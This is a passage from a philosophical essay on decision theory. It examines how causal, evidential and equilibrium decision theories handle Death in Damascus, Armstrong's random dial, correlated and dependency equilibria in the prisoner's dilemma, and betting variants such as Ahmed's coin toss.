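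The difference between the two lines is (1 − *p*) · [U(A | B) − U(B | B)]. B isn't ratifiable, so an agent who is sure of choosing B prefers A, which makes this difference positive. An agent who has decided on the mixed act therefore prefers A to it and, by the same argument, also prefers B to it.

In the Damascus case, a wheel that sends the agent to Aleppo with probability 0.4995 scores −0.4995, while choosing either city scores 499.5. So −0.4995, which was only a forecast when the agent was undecided, is the correct score for the wheel.

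According to Plommer, Wallace recommends choosing at random if Death is a very good predictor, but is less sure of this if Death's powers amount to prophecy. That doubt is well founded because, as Plommer says, the point of the story is that nobody can cheat Death, and someone who tossed a coin would escape him half the time if he foresaw only the probabilities.

Plommer concludes that rational choice can't require ratifiability, since in these problems no option, pure or mixed, would be ratifiable. He accepts Joyce's view of what the agent should believe at the end of deliberation, but not everything Joyce says about what the agent may then do.

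### Draws that are independent of the state

Death may foresee a coin toss, but it is hard to believe that a brain lesion could be correlated with one. Joyce considers such a case on a slide headed "Mixed Acts: No Panacea", for a 2009 talk. Mary, from Murder Lesion, can use a random device to decide whether to shoot. If the draw is independent of the lesion, and her decision to use the device is no evidence about whether she has the lesion, then the probability that she has it doesn't change and the averaging method is correct.

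Letting Mary randomize still doesn't give her a ratifiable option while the pure acts differ in score. In the version on the slides, she initially thinks there is a 30% chance that she has the lesion, and shooting is worth −10 to her if she has it and 10 if she doesn't. Shooting then scores 4, refraining scores 0, and tossing a fair coin scores 2, so she would rather shoot than toss. In game theory, a mixed act can make the alternatives tie because the opponent has anticipated it, but Mary has no opponent to anticipate hers.

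At equilibrium, shooting, refraining and tossing the coin all score 0. Joyce permits either act outright and any mixture of the two. Plommer objects that permitting the mixtures rests on the same mistaken average.

They are both right, but about different draws. If the coin is independent of the lesion, the mixture ties with the pure acts and Joyce's permission stands. But suppose the "mixed act" is Mary letting her own wavering decide, and people with the lesion shoot more often than others when they decide this way. The mixed act then scores −4.2, the overall payoff she expected with the earlier illustrative figures, so she should prefer either pure act to it.

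Plommer discusses a similar objection to his treatment of Egan's psychopath button. In Plommer's version, a man thinks it 95% likely that he is a psychopath if he presses the button and 5% likely if he doesn't. The pure acts, pressing and not pressing, tie when his probability of pressing is 1/22. Plommer scores the corresponding mixed act at about −4.3. A critic may object that the man could decide by tossing a coin, and that the toss would not be evidence about whether he is a psychopath.

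Plommer replies that a coin of this kind would contradict the description of the case, in which pressing is strong evidence of being a psychopath. This seems too quick. The man could consistently believe that 95% of people who press outright are psychopaths and that people who press because of a coin toss are no more likely to be psychopaths than people who refrain because of one. The coin does add an option that the original case didn't describe, and Plommer can fairly say, as he also does, that he is discussing the original.

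The agent also has to be bound by the coin toss. Joyce points out that an agent can often ignore the result of a random device. If so, the statistics about people who shoot may already include people who tossed a coin and then decided whether to follow the result.

### Armstrong's dial

In *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step*, Armstrong uses an external random draw for a different purpose. He wants to show that equilibrium CDT changes its advice when someone changes the problem in a way that makes no causal difference. His argument goes like this:

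1. Instead of choosing between staying and fleeing, the agent outputs a number X between 0 and 1. One can think of it as setting a dial.
2. A random process then produces a number Z, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent goes to Aleppo if Z is less than X and stays in Damascus otherwise, so its chance of fleeing is X.
3. Death foresees both X and Z, and therefore goes to Aleppo exactly when the agent does.
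4. When the agent considers the setting X = *x*, it updates its opinion of Death to match. It now expects Death to be in Aleppo if and only if Z is less than *x*.
5. Death finds the agent at every setting, so the setting affects only the expected fare. The value of X = *x* is −*x*, and the best choice is X = 0, which means staying in Damascus for certain.

The agent was undecided between the cities without the dial, but with it the agent stays, as an FDT agent would. Armstrong says the dial shouldn't make any causal difference, because the agent knows how Z is distributed and has only moved its randomness from inside itself to outside.

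One could object to the first step, since on Arntzenius's view an agent with a dial faces a new problem with infinitely many new options. But a causalist shouldn't rely much on this objection. It would still be awkward if equilibrium CDT left an agent undecided when the agent itself produced the randomness, but required it to stay when a machine produced the same randomness.

The fourth step is much weaker. The agent doesn't learn that it will choose a setting merely by considering it, so its evidence about Death stays the same as it asks what each setting would cause. But the fourth step has the agent assess each setting on the assumption that Death predicted that one.

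EDT evaluates acts this way, and it recommends staying even in the original problem. The update changes the advice, and the dial is unnecessary.

Plommer had already considered and rejected a rule of this kind. He asks how an agent who expects to use one probability should score a different one. He argues that if we assume the predictor would have foreseen the new act equally well, we ignore that the prediction is already made. If the new probability would lead to a different act, it would also make the prediction wrong.

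The fourth step fails because Death has already made his prediction. It would be correct if Death read the dial and saw Z before travelling, since the setting would then cause him to go where the agent goes.

### Holding the predicted setting fixed

An agent that keeps to the causal standard can calculate the value of each setting without the fourth step. The calculation adapts Plommer's formula for the game show to Armstrong's dial, and is not Armstrong's own.

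Let *w* be the setting that Death predicted. Death goes to Aleppo if Z is less than *w*, and the agent goes there if Z is less than *x*. The agent influences neither *w* nor Z. It escapes exactly when Z falls between *x* and *w*, because then one of them goes to Aleppo and the other doesn't. Since Z is equally likely to fall anywhere, the chance of this is the distance between *x* and *w*. The value of choosing *x* is therefore

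V(*x*) = 1,000 · E|*x* − *w*| − *x*

where E|*x* − *w*| is the expected distance, averaged over the agent's beliefs about what Death predicted.

Plommer's formula for the game show is 10*q* + 100|*p* − *q*|, where *p* is the probability of opening A that the contestant actually adopts and *q* is the probability she is considering. To derive it, he has to assume that raising the probability of an act would never stop her from performing it. Armstrong's construction guarantees this because the agent compares the same Z with whichever setting it chooses.

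Suppose the agent is sure it will set the dial to 0.4995. The table shows how it would rate various settings if it held the prediction fixed, first against Death and then against Average Death, who knows the agent's probabilities but not the draw. The last column uses Armstrong's update.

| Setting considered | Death, prediction held fixed | Average Death, prediction held fixed | Death, with Armstrong's update |
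|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 499.5 | 499.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 249.25 | 499.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.4995 | −0.4995 | 499.5 | −0.4995 |
| 0.75 | 249.75 | 499.5 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 499.5 | 499.5 | −1 |

Against Death, the setting the agent expects to choose is the worst one on the dial, because the further it moved from that setting, the more often it would do something Death hadn't foreseen. It can't settle at either end. If it is sure it will choose 0, V(*x*) is 999*x*, so it prefers 1. If it is sure it will choose 1, V(*x*) is 1,000 − 1,001*x*, so it prefers 0.

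To find the equilibrium, suppose the agent gives some probability to settings strictly between 0 and 1. The graph of V never bends downwards, and it now bends upwards somewhere between 0 and 1, so it can't be flat and can't reach its highest point between the ends. V is therefore higher at one or both ends of the dial than at any setting between them, so the agent shifts its probability to the ends.

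Let *q* now be its probability of choosing X = 1, with the rest on X = 0. Then

V(0) = 1,000*q*

V(1) = 1,000(1 − *q*) − 1

These are equal when *q* is 999/2000, so at equilibrium the agent expects to choose X = 1 with probability 999/2000 and X = 0 with probability 1001/2000. It rates both options at 499.5.

But X = 1 is the same as fleeing, and X = 0 is the same as staying. The overall chance of fleeing is 0.4995, the causal expected utility is 499.5, and the payoff the agent can actually expect is −0.4995, all unchanged from the case without the dial. Z has no effect on where the agent goes at either end of the dial, so the only remaining randomness is the agent's indecision.

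Armstrong also gets this distribution, by letting the agent be undecided about X and having Death draw his prediction of X from the agent's probabilities. He notes that the more spread out these probabilities are, the harder the agent is to predict. He thinks equilibrium CDT would have to give this result to be consistent, but asks whether it is a fair way to evaluate the agent's options.

A fallible predictor complicates the formula, because one must also decide how often the prediction would be right when a new setting leads to a different act. For the psychopath button, Plommer tries a natural answer: keep the proportion of psychopaths the same as among people who actually act the other way. As before, the mixture the man expects to use is the worst available, and his ratings rise in a straight line towards each pure act.

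Moving the randomness outside therefore doesn't destabilise equilibrium CDT. The theory's advice changes only if the agent also adopts Armstrong's update, which a causal decision theorist has an independent reason to reject.

### Does the agent use what it knows about Death?

Armstrong also argues that an agent who is undecided about X in this way overlooks evidence, because it responds correctly to Average Death but fails to notice that it faces Death. The difference between the two cases is surely relevant, and Joyce insists that an agent use all the relevant information. Armstrong therefore thinks the agent should value each setting at −*x* even when it is undecided among them, and then average those values.

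He expects the objection that this is no longer causal, and replies that the equilibrium procedure has already undermined the strictly causal approach. Let P_X be the probabilities with which the agent chooses each setting. He says it "feels daft" to let the agent update on Average Death's knowledge of P_X but not on Death's knowledge of X, when only one more random draw separates them. The equilibrium procedure doesn't let the agent use Death's foreknowledge of this draw, even if the agent knows that Death has it.

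The charge is slightly overstated. As the table shows, an agent that is sure of the setting 0.4995 can stay there against Average Death but wants to leave it against Death. Holding the prediction fixed, the agent does use its knowledge of who can foresee the draw when it decides whether to rely on a random device. But it finishes deliberating with the same probability of fleeing and the same ratings against both predictors, even though it expects to gain 499.5 from one encounter and to die in the other.

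Armstrong's remedy has to be repeated for Average Death. Averaging the values −*x* gives FDT's answer to Death, but FDT's answer to Average Death is to flee with probability 1999/4000. Average Death responds to P_X, so to reach this answer the agent has to choose P_X directly, updating on each one it considers. The agent could then be undecided among choices of P_X, and a predictor who knew only the probabilities of those choices would require another level. Armstrong finds adding levels like this clunky and prefers to call equilibrium CDT "unstable under recursion" and a partial version of FDT.

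Recursion alone doesn't make it unstable either. If the agent chooses P_X while holding Average Death's prediction of P_X fixed, it again settles at an overall probability of 999/2000. Each level changes the answer only because Armstrong applies his update there. The tower does show that an agent who wants to count the whole dependence must know what the predictor responds to and treat that as its option, whether it is an act, a dial setting or a set of probabilities.

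A causalist still needs to explain why the agent may disregard what it knows about Death. Joyce's slides contain one possible answer. He counts information as relevant only if using it would change the causal expected utility of some available act. Whether Death foresees the final draw doesn't change the causal expected utility of staying or fleeing at equilibrium. By this definition it is irrelevant to the choice between the cities, and Full Information doesn't require the agent to act on it. The answer is consistent, but it will satisfy only people who already accept the causal standard, because that standard is part of the definition.

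Joyce also discusses what Mary would learn from how she breaks a tie. If the lesion is merely correlated with how people pick, and has no causal connection with what their ways of picking bring about, he regards this evidence as irrelevant to what she should do. This seems wrong in the Damascus case. If the man learned that he was going to pick Aleppo, he would learn that Damascus was safe, which is information about what staying would cause. His inclinations have no more causal influence on Death's appointment book than his pick does, yet the procedure depends on his treating them as evidence.

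A better reply, also given earlier on Mary's behalf, is that the man doesn't have this evidence until he has picked. Plommer doubts that the line between leaning and picking is so sharp. Someone who sees his own hand moving towards the button should become at least slightly more confident that he will press it, and if he starts at equilibrium, any increase is enough to make him prefer not pressing it.

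Even if the line is sharp, the reply addresses only the man's ignorance of which city he will pick. He knows before he picks that Death will be in whichever city he chooses, and that going to one of them costs him a fare. To justify ignoring this knowledge, the causalist has to rely on the claim that the man's choice can't affect where Death is.

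## Equilibria that keep guess and choice correlated

The man in Damascus may accept that his choice can't affect where Death is, but he still knows that the two are correlated. One can therefore start from the joint distribution of acts and guesses and ask which distributions a rational agent could settle on. Game theorists have proposed several answers for games between players, and these also apply if a predictor replaces one of the players.

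### Three conditions on a joint distribution

Let P(a, s) be the probability that the agent performs act *a* and the predictor guesses *s*, and let *b* be any other act. Each condition must hold for every act *a* with positive probability.

- Nash equilibrium: P(a, s) = P(a) · P(s), and Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s) ≥ Σₛ P(s) · u(b, s)
- Correlated equilibrium: Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s) ≥ Σₛ P(s | a) · u(b, s)
- Dependency equilibrium: Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s) ≥ Σₛ P(s | b) · u(b, s)

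*Dependency Equilibria*, by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, sets out the three conditions side by side for games with any number of players. In a game, every player has to satisfy the condition. A predictor need not have preferences, so in a prediction problem only the agent has to satisfy it, and the predictor's accuracy determines the conditional probabilities.

In a Nash equilibrium, the act and the guess are independent, so the agent evaluates every act with the same probabilities. In a correlated equilibrium, the agent updates on having chosen *a*, then compares *a* with *b* using those updated probabilities for both. In a dependency equilibrium, the agent evaluates each act with the probabilities conditional on choosing that act.

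Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. Game theorists illustrate it with a mediator who draws a combination of acts at random and tells each player only her own act. In one example, two players can each yield or fight. They get 6 each if both yield and 0 each if both fight, and if only one fights, she gets 7 and the other gets 2. Half the time, the mediator tells both players to yield. Otherwise, the mediator tells one of them, chosen at random, to fight and the other to yield. A player who hears "yield" thinks the other will yield with probability 2/3, so yielding and fighting are both worth 14/3 to her. A player who hears "fight" knows that the other will yield, so she gets 7 by fighting and would get 6 by yielding. Neither has a reason to disobey, and each expects 5.25, compared with 14/3 in the Nash equilibrium where both yield with the same probability.

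If both players always yield, each gets 6, but this isn't a correlated equilibrium because each would rather fight an opponent who is sure to yield. It is a dependency equilibrium if each player thinks that, given that she fights, the other yields with a probability of at most 6/7.

Wolfgang Spohn, who had argued alongside Levi that a deliberating agent shouldn't predict its own acts, invented dependency equilibrium. In *Dependency Equilibria* (2007), he recalls that he had the idea 24 years earlier and put it aside because it seemed to make little sense.

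### Demski's rule and Jeffrey's

Abram Demski, who writes on decision theory, arrived at the correlated-equilibrium condition while looking for a rule for a single agent. He imagined a football fan who always forgets which team is his favourite but almost always buys its merchandise on impulse. The fan is choosing among mugs for several teams and would hate to own the wrong one. Before he chooses, each mug is more likely to be wrong than right, so under CDT he buys none. But whichever mug he picks is probably the right one, and an agent following plain CDT doesn't use this fact.

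Demski therefore proposed that the chosen act must be the best intervention after the agent updates on having chosen it. This is Aumann's condition with the agent's own choice in place of the mediator's message. Every mug passes the test, since picking it is evidence that it is the right one. Buying nothing also passes, because the fan learns nothing about his team from that choice, so the rule permits the good outcome but doesn't ensure it.

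Demski later recognised his rule as *ratifiability*, which Richard Jeffrey had introduced in *The Logic of Decision* to bring EDT into line with CDT where they disagreed. As a formula, *a* is ratifiable if

Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s) ≥ Σₛ P(s | a) · u(b, s) for every alternative *b*

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, an agent that has decided to take one box expects $990,000 from doing so. With the same probabilities, it would expect $991,000 from taking both boxes, so taking one box isn't ratifiable.

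The probabilities in the formula come from conditioning on an act, as in EDT, but they stay the same while the agent compares its options, as in CDT. Skyrms showed that, on a reasonable interpretation, an EDT agent that insists on ratifiability selects the acts that CDT would recommend to an agent that already knew which act it would select. Demski had hoped to combine the strengths of the two theories, and in a sense he did, but the agent still compares its options causally.

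### Why ratifiability excludes an accurate Death

Suppose the man might stay and might flee, and both acts have to be ratifiable. If he has decided to stay, staying is worth 1,000 · P(Aleppo | stay) and fleeing is worth 999 − 1,000 · P(Aleppo | stay), where "Aleppo" again means that Death is there. Staying is at least as good only if

P(Aleppo | stay) ≥ 0.4995

If he has decided to flee, the same comparison uses P(Aleppo | flee), and fleeing has to come out at least as good. This requires

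P(Aleppo | flee) ≤ 0.4995

Death must therefore be at least as likely to be in Aleppo when the man stays as when he flees. The guess and the choice can be independent or negatively correlated, but an accurate predictor needs them to be positively correlated. Death finds the man with a probability of at most 0.5005 if he stays and at most 0.4995 if he flees. So the two acts can't both be ratifiable if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

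A correlated equilibrium doesn't allow for more correlation than this, because each player must have a reason to follow the mediator's instructions. The man wants only to avoid Death, so he will go where he is told only if his instructions make it at least as likely as not that Death is in the other city. If Death is also a player, who wants to find the man, he will go where he is told only if his instructions make it at least as likely as not that the man is there. The man's condition rules out a positive correlation and Death's rules out a negative one, so their choices must be independent. Spohn reaches the same result for Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Its only correlated equilibrium is its only Nash equilibrium.

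A causalist must therefore give up either the predictor's accuracy or the requirement that every act the agent might perform be ratifiable. Joyce gives up the requirement when he lets the agent pick either city. One could instead insist that nobody can reliably foresee how an undecided agent will break a tie, so that the best available predictor is Average Death. But whatever breaks the tie presumably has causes, and Death might know them. Joyce's choice seems better, since a decision theory shouldn't depend on how good predictors can be.

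Demski also stopped requiring acts to be ratifiable, because some problems have no ratifiable act. Like Joyce, he required only that the agent's choice probabilities be in equilibrium. He acknowledged that an agent facing Death would then flee about half the time, to no purpose.

### Staying in Damascus

Under Spohn's condition, the man values staying at 1,000 · P(Aleppo | stay) and fleeing at 999 − 1,000 · P(Aleppo | flee). If Death is infallible, these values are 0 and −1, so he stays.

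| Condition | What must hold if both acts have positive probability |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | P(Aleppo given stay) = P(Aleppo given flee) = 0.4995 |
| Correlated equilibrium | P(Aleppo given stay) ≥ 0.4995 ≥ P(Aleppo given flee) |
| Dependency equilibrium | P(Aleppo given stay) + P(Aleppo given flee) = 0.999 |

The last row allows a very accurate predictor. If Death finds 99.1% of the people who stay and 99% of those who flee, each act is worth 9, and the man can remain undecided without thinking that Death has become any easier to escape. But the tie depends on that small difference in accuracy. If Death is equally accurate about both acts, the two probabilities add up to 1, and staying is better by the fare.

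When the man is certain to stay, fleeing has probability zero, so P(Aleppo | flee) is undefined. Spohn therefore considers sequences of distributions that give every combination positive probability and converge to the one being tested. That distribution is a dependency equilibrium if the inequality holds in the limit for at least one such sequence. Staying qualifies, because in some sequences Death almost always follows the man on the rare occasions when he flees. Fleeing to meet Death in Aleppo fails for every sequence, because its utility is −1 and the utility of staying can't be less than 0.

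Mathematicians who study these equilibria often require the conditional payoffs to be *equal*, even for acts with probability zero. *Dependency equilibria* (Portakal and Windisch 2024) does this, which makes the equations easier to handle. In Damascus, though, Spohn's inequality is the right requirement, because it lets a man who is sure to stay reject fleeing for being worse. Equality would hold for him only if fleeing were also worth 0, so Death would have to miss him once in a thousand times when he fled.

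Against Average Death, Spohn's condition gives the same 0.4995 as EDT and equilibrium CDT, so all three miss the optimum. A joint distribution shows how often each guess accompanies each act, but not how the distribution would change if the agent had different choice probabilities. Spohn's condition and EDT therefore also omit the term that equilibrium CDT leaves out.

### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

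Spohn devised his condition with a different problem in mind, the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who can't communicate must each cooperate or defect. In his version, they get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does.

So cooperating is never ratifiable. Even if a player who has decided to cooperate is certain that the other will too, she would get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Joint defection is the only Nash equilibrium and the only correlated equilibrium. Spohn thinks this nearly refutes the theory of rationality behind it, particularly because the same reasoning implies that two fully rational players should defect in every round of a game they know will last a hundred rounds.

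If each player instead uses the conditional probabilities, cooperating is worth 2 · P(other cooperates | I cooperate) and defecting is worth 1 + 2 · P(other cooperates | I defect). Cooperating is at least as good when the first probability exceeds the second by ½ or more. If the other player is equally likely to match her choice whether she cooperates or defects, the probability of a match must be at least 75%.

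Spohn finds two families of dependency equilibria. In the first, both players cooperate with the same probability:

| Probability that each cooperates | Both cooperate | Both defect | Each of the two mismatches | Each player expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the second family, the players can have different expected payoffs. At one extreme, they both cooperate, both defect, or only the second player cooperates, each with probability 1/3. The first player's expected payoff is then 2 and the second's is 1, but neither player expects more from one act than from the other, given her own conditional probabilities.

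In the prisoner's dilemma, the best dependency equilibrium for both players is certain cooperation, but joint defection is one too, as is every Nash equilibrium. Spohn also proves that any definite combination of acts is a dependency equilibrium if everyone does at least as well in it as in some Nash equilibrium. For joint cooperation, the proof mixes in a tiny chance of joint defection, so that if one player defects, the other does too. This makes cooperation consistent, but only for players who believe their choices are correlated in this way. A player who thinks the other's choice is independent of her own can consistently defect.

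### A large set of equilibria

Spohn complained that his equilibria were "a messy business" to compute, because the conditions lead to quadratic equations or worse. Mathematicians have since studied these equations. Portakal and Sturmfels (2022), in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria*, clear the fractions from the equations for equal conditional payoffs and call the set of solutions the *Spohn variety*. The Nash equilibria in which every act has positive probability are the points of this set where the players' acts are independent.

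For a typical game with two players and two acts each, the Spohn variety is an elliptic curve. For the prisoner's dilemma it splits into two simpler curves, which are Spohn's two families. Adding a third player with two acts typically raises the variety's dimension from one to four, whereas the game then has at most two Nash equilibria in which every player randomises. *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (2025) describes one program that can derive the variety's equations.

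Some of the solutions make no sense as choices. In a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs, Portakal and Windisch list the outcome where one player cooperates and the other defects as a dependency equilibrium. The cooperator gets −10 but would have got at least −5 by defecting. The outcome qualifies only because their definition allows the approximating sequence to contain numbers that aren't probabilities. For defecting to have an expected payoff as low as −10, one of its two possible payoffs must have a negative weight. Spohn's definition excludes this case. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) returns to his definition for the boundary cases and shows that, under it, every Nash equilibrium of a game with two players and two acts is a dependency equilibrium.

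Another recent proposal narrows the set by restricting which players' choices may be correlated. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) represents the permitted dependencies with a graph whose vertices are the players. Such a graph could be used for an agent who faces several predictors, only some of them reliable. But the modeller must first choose the graph's edges, which the mathematics doesn't determine.

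### Spohn's causal story

Spohn argues that when two players' choices are correlated but neither influences the other, the choices may have a common cause. He develops this explanation in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, which he published in 2003 after more than twenty years as a committed two-boxer.

Standard causal models treat an agent's act as having no causes within the model, since the agent is free to set it as it likes. Spohn adds a variable for the agent's *decision situation*, meaning its beliefs and desires at the time it decides, which cause the act. In Newcomb's problem, one can then draw the causes in two ways:

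- Some earlier factor causes both the prediction and the agent's decision situation. This is Eells's picture, in which an agent that knows itself takes both boxes, and it also fits the smoking lesion.
- The decision situation comes before the prediction and causes both it and the act. An agent that has decided to take one box has thereby caused the predictor to expect this, and the million is there.

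The second picture seems to contradict the story, in which the agent decides while standing in front of the boxes. Spohn replies that the agent can regard itself as having decided long ago and now just carrying out the decision. He even thinks it would be rational to place the decision early, because an early decision has higher expected utility.

Spohn compares this to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which someone will pay you $1,000 if a brain scanner finds at midnight that you intend to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin the next day. You get the money whether or not you drink. Many people think you can't form the intention because you know you will have no reason to drink the next day. Spohn thinks you can decide today, and that the decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. On his view, your own picture of the situation can't include a second decision tomorrow,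 because planning to decide tomorrow would mean you hadn't decided today.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the two players' decision situations influence each other over time. Spohn and colleagues note that the criminals in the original story have had a long joint career, during which their beliefs could have become entangled, and that they needn't abandon these beliefs when the police separate them. Spohn is less certain about this than about Newcomb's problem.

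The story does show that a correlation need not involve magic or backward causation. It is harder to apply to Damascus, where Death drew up his appointment book weeks ago and the man has only just heard about it. His decision to stay could have caused the entry only if he had, in effect, made it by then. Spohn allows the decision to lie as far back as the beginning of the agent's rationality, so he could say that the man has long been disposed to stay in situations like this. A causalist can accept that such a disposition is useful, but she denies that the man has any reason to stick to it tonight. Spohn answers that the man shouldn't reopen the question, but if he does, Spohn has no argument that would make him stay.

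Spohn says something similar about the prisoners, who are free to break the entanglement, "in which case they defect". This seems to be where the two conditions differ: in a correlated equilibrium, a player can't gain by breaking the correlation and using what she has learned from it, whereas a dependency equilibrium only rules out gains from changing her act while the correlation holds. If Death is infallible, the man can't break the correlation, so Spohn's dependency equilibrium seems to suit his case better. But a causalist will still evaluate each act holding Death's location fixed.

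### Is this just evidential decision theory?

For a single agent, the two sides of the dependency condition are the EDT scores of two acts. The condition adds only that the agent's beliefs about itself must agree with its ratings of the acts. EDT already recommended that the man stay in Damascus, without any appeal to equilibrium. Spohn and colleagues say that dependency equilibria "build on evidential decision theory", as Nash equilibria build on CDT, but they deny that accepting these equilibria requires accepting EDT, because the correlations have a causal explanation.

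Spohn had anticipated the objection that his theory would also imply that people shouldn't smoke. He answers that only Eells's picture fits the smoking case, because a smoker can't place her decision before the lesion, whereas someone facing a predictor can place hers before the prediction. Smoking therefore remains rational even if taking two boxes isn't.

This answer saves the theory from a bad verdict, but the equilibrium condition plays no part in that. With the probabilities from the earlier lesion example, the condition favours abstaining, as EDT did. The causal model changes those probabilities before the condition applies to them. So anyone who wants to treat the predictor and the lesion differently has to defend Spohn's claim about when the decision takes place.

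*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny 2017) does not use conditional probabilities. In its *perfectly transparent equilibrium*, if a player had chosen differently, the other player would have anticipated that choice instead. Players who reason this way discard every outcome in which someone gets less than she could have guaranteed herself, then repeat the process with the outcomes that remain. At most one outcome survives, and in the prisoner's dilemma it is joint cooperation. This avoids Spohn's surplus of equilibria, though some games have no equilibrium at all. It also avoids treating mere evidence as a reason to act, but only by assuming that the prediction would have been different if the player had chosen differently, which a strict causalist denies.

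## Bets that turn on the agent's own forecast

At equilibrium, the man in Damascus rates both cities as if he had an even chance of surviving, though he is certain he will die. A causalist can defend this by saying that he should use the ratings to choose and the forecast to predict. But suppose someone offers him a bet that he must accept or refuse in the same act as choosing a city. The bet is then part of the act, so he evaluates it with the causal ratings.

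### A ticket that pays on survival

*Death in Damascus* describes such a bet from Eliezer Yudkowsky. A ticket costs $1 and pays $11 if the buyer survives. The agent presses one of four buttons to choose both its city and whether to buy the ticket. This version omits the fare to Aleppo.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, no ticket | Dies | Lives |
| Flee, no ticket | Lives | Dies |
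| Stay with ticket | Dies, −$1 | Lives, +$10 |
| Flee with ticket | Lives, +$10 | Dies, −$1 |

Let *y* again be the probability that Death is in Aleppo. Under CDT, the ticket adds 11*y* − 1 dollars to the value of staying and 10 − 11*y* dollars to the value of fleeing. An agent that thinks it has only a 0.01% chance of travelling, and doesn't update on its own inclinations, will value the ticket at almost $10 and flee with it. Once it sees itself fleeing, it knows the ticket is worthless. The bookmaker can then buy the ticket back for a cent and keep 99 cents.

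Updating to equilibrium brings *y* to ½, where the ticket looks worth $4.50 whichever city the agent chooses. The agent still buys it, and against Death it loses $1 every time. No belief about Death would stop it from buying, because CDT always favours a city that seems to offer at least an even chance of survival, and at those odds the ticket looks worth at least $4.50. Against Average Death, who knows only the agent's probabilities, the ticket is worth $4.50, because the agent survives half the time. The agent buys for the same reason in both cases, although it knows which predictor it faces.

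The agent buys the ticket only when it chooses the city and decides about the ticket with the same button press. If the bookmaker had called an hour earlier, the agent would have treated its coming choice of city as another fact to forecast, concluded that it was going to die, and refused. It would also refuse if it could choose the city first and consider the ticket a moment later.

Joyce holds that only evidence available before the decision counts. The man can't find out which city is safe until he has chosen, so Joyce's view suggests that nobody should blame him for choosing the wrong one.

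The defence works less well for the ticket. Even without knowing where Death is, the man knows that the ticket will lose, because he knows that Death will be wherever he goes. Joyce could again reply that this knowledge isn't relevant in his sense, since it doesn't change any button's causal expected utility. But the man is now certain to lose a dollar that he could have kept by pressing the other button for the same city.

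### Ahmed's coin

Arif Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) changes the problem by adding an offer worth accepting. For a small fee, a merchant will toss a fair coin to decide where the man goes. Death can foresee whether the man will accept but not how the coin will land, so accepting would cut the man's chance of dying from nearly 1 to ½.

Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, sets out Ahmed's proof that CDT never recommends the coin. If survival is worth 10 and the fee is *d*, the options score

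Stay: 10*y*

Flee: 10(1 − *y*)

Toss the coin: 5 − *d*

The first two scores add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more. The coin always scores less than 5. At equilibrium, the man gives each city a probability of ½ and the coin a probability of zero. Under EDT, the cities score almost nothing, so he should pay any fee up to nearly 5.

Lu accepts the proof but denies that tossing the coin is the only rational choice. One of his arguments is that an undecided man can act as his own coin, so he has no reason to pay for another. This is right if Death can't foresee how the man will break the tie. Ahmed assumes Death can, but Lu doubts that this is coherent. He says even a perfect simulation of the man's deliberation would take Death only as far as the tie. But a simulation could also include whatever breaks the tie. If the man were a deterministic computer program and Death had its source code,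 Death could run it to the end and see what it chooses.

Lu also compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of the shots he faces. You have a gadget that makes your leg kick left or right at random but leaves a small scar. In the first case, the goalkeeper reads your movements as you kick, and you should obviously use the gadget. In the second, he picks a side when you walk onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu hopes most people will agree that the gadget is useless in the second case.

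The gadget's usefulness depends on the goalkeeper's record in this second case. If he saves only half the shots he faces with his eyes closed, an ordinary kick already has an even chance and the gadget adds nothing. If he still saves 99%, people who use the gadget score about fifty times as often as people who don't. Lu replies that anyone who finds such a goalkeeper unbelievable should find Death unbelievable too. That is fair, but it gives someone who believes in the goalkeeper no reason to refuse the gadget.

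Schwarz, in *Dicing with death*, separates four cases by what Death can foresee, and gives the average payoff in each:

| What Death can foresee | CDT, if it leaves the man undecided | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − *d* |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − *d* |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in the first two cases, but the comparison is a little unfair to EDT. An evidentialist who knows his own choice probabilities can end up as undecided in those cases as a causalist.

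Ahmed's example is the third case, and Schwarz denies that CDT recommends indecision in it. He argues that the value of being undecided, Skyrms's status quo, needn't be the average of the options' scores. If Death foresees how the tie will be broken, a man undecided between the cities is certain to die, so his indecision is worth 0. Staying, fleeing and tossing the coin all look better, so he can't remain undecided. But he can't settle on the coin either, because once he is sure he will toss it, going straight to Aleppo offers the same even chance of survival without the fee. CDT then has no equilibrium to recommend.

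Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd. If the fee were the loss of both arms, he says, a man confident of tossing the coin might well think it better just to go to Aleppo. He suggests that decision theory may not settle the case, or may need a further rule for ranking states that aren't equilibria. If the rule ranks states by how well the man would expect to do in each, deciding to toss the coin comes first.

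The same treatment would deal with the ticket. A man who holds a ticket and is torn between the two cities expects to lose $1, so that state isn't stable, and the further rule would rank every state in which he buys the ticket below the corresponding state in which he doesn't. But on this measure, the value of being sure of an option is its EDT score, so the causalist avoids the loss by letting EDT decide whenever CDT has no equilibrium. He also has to give up the equilibrium at 999/2000, since the original Damascus problem lacks one for the same reason.

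### Two boxes for sale

Lu concedes that causal decision theorists will do badly if Ahmed's case is genuine and the man can't randomise for himself, but he blames the bad situation Death has put them in. Causal decision theorists say the same about finding an empty box in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) removes this excuse by letting the agent walk away at no cost.

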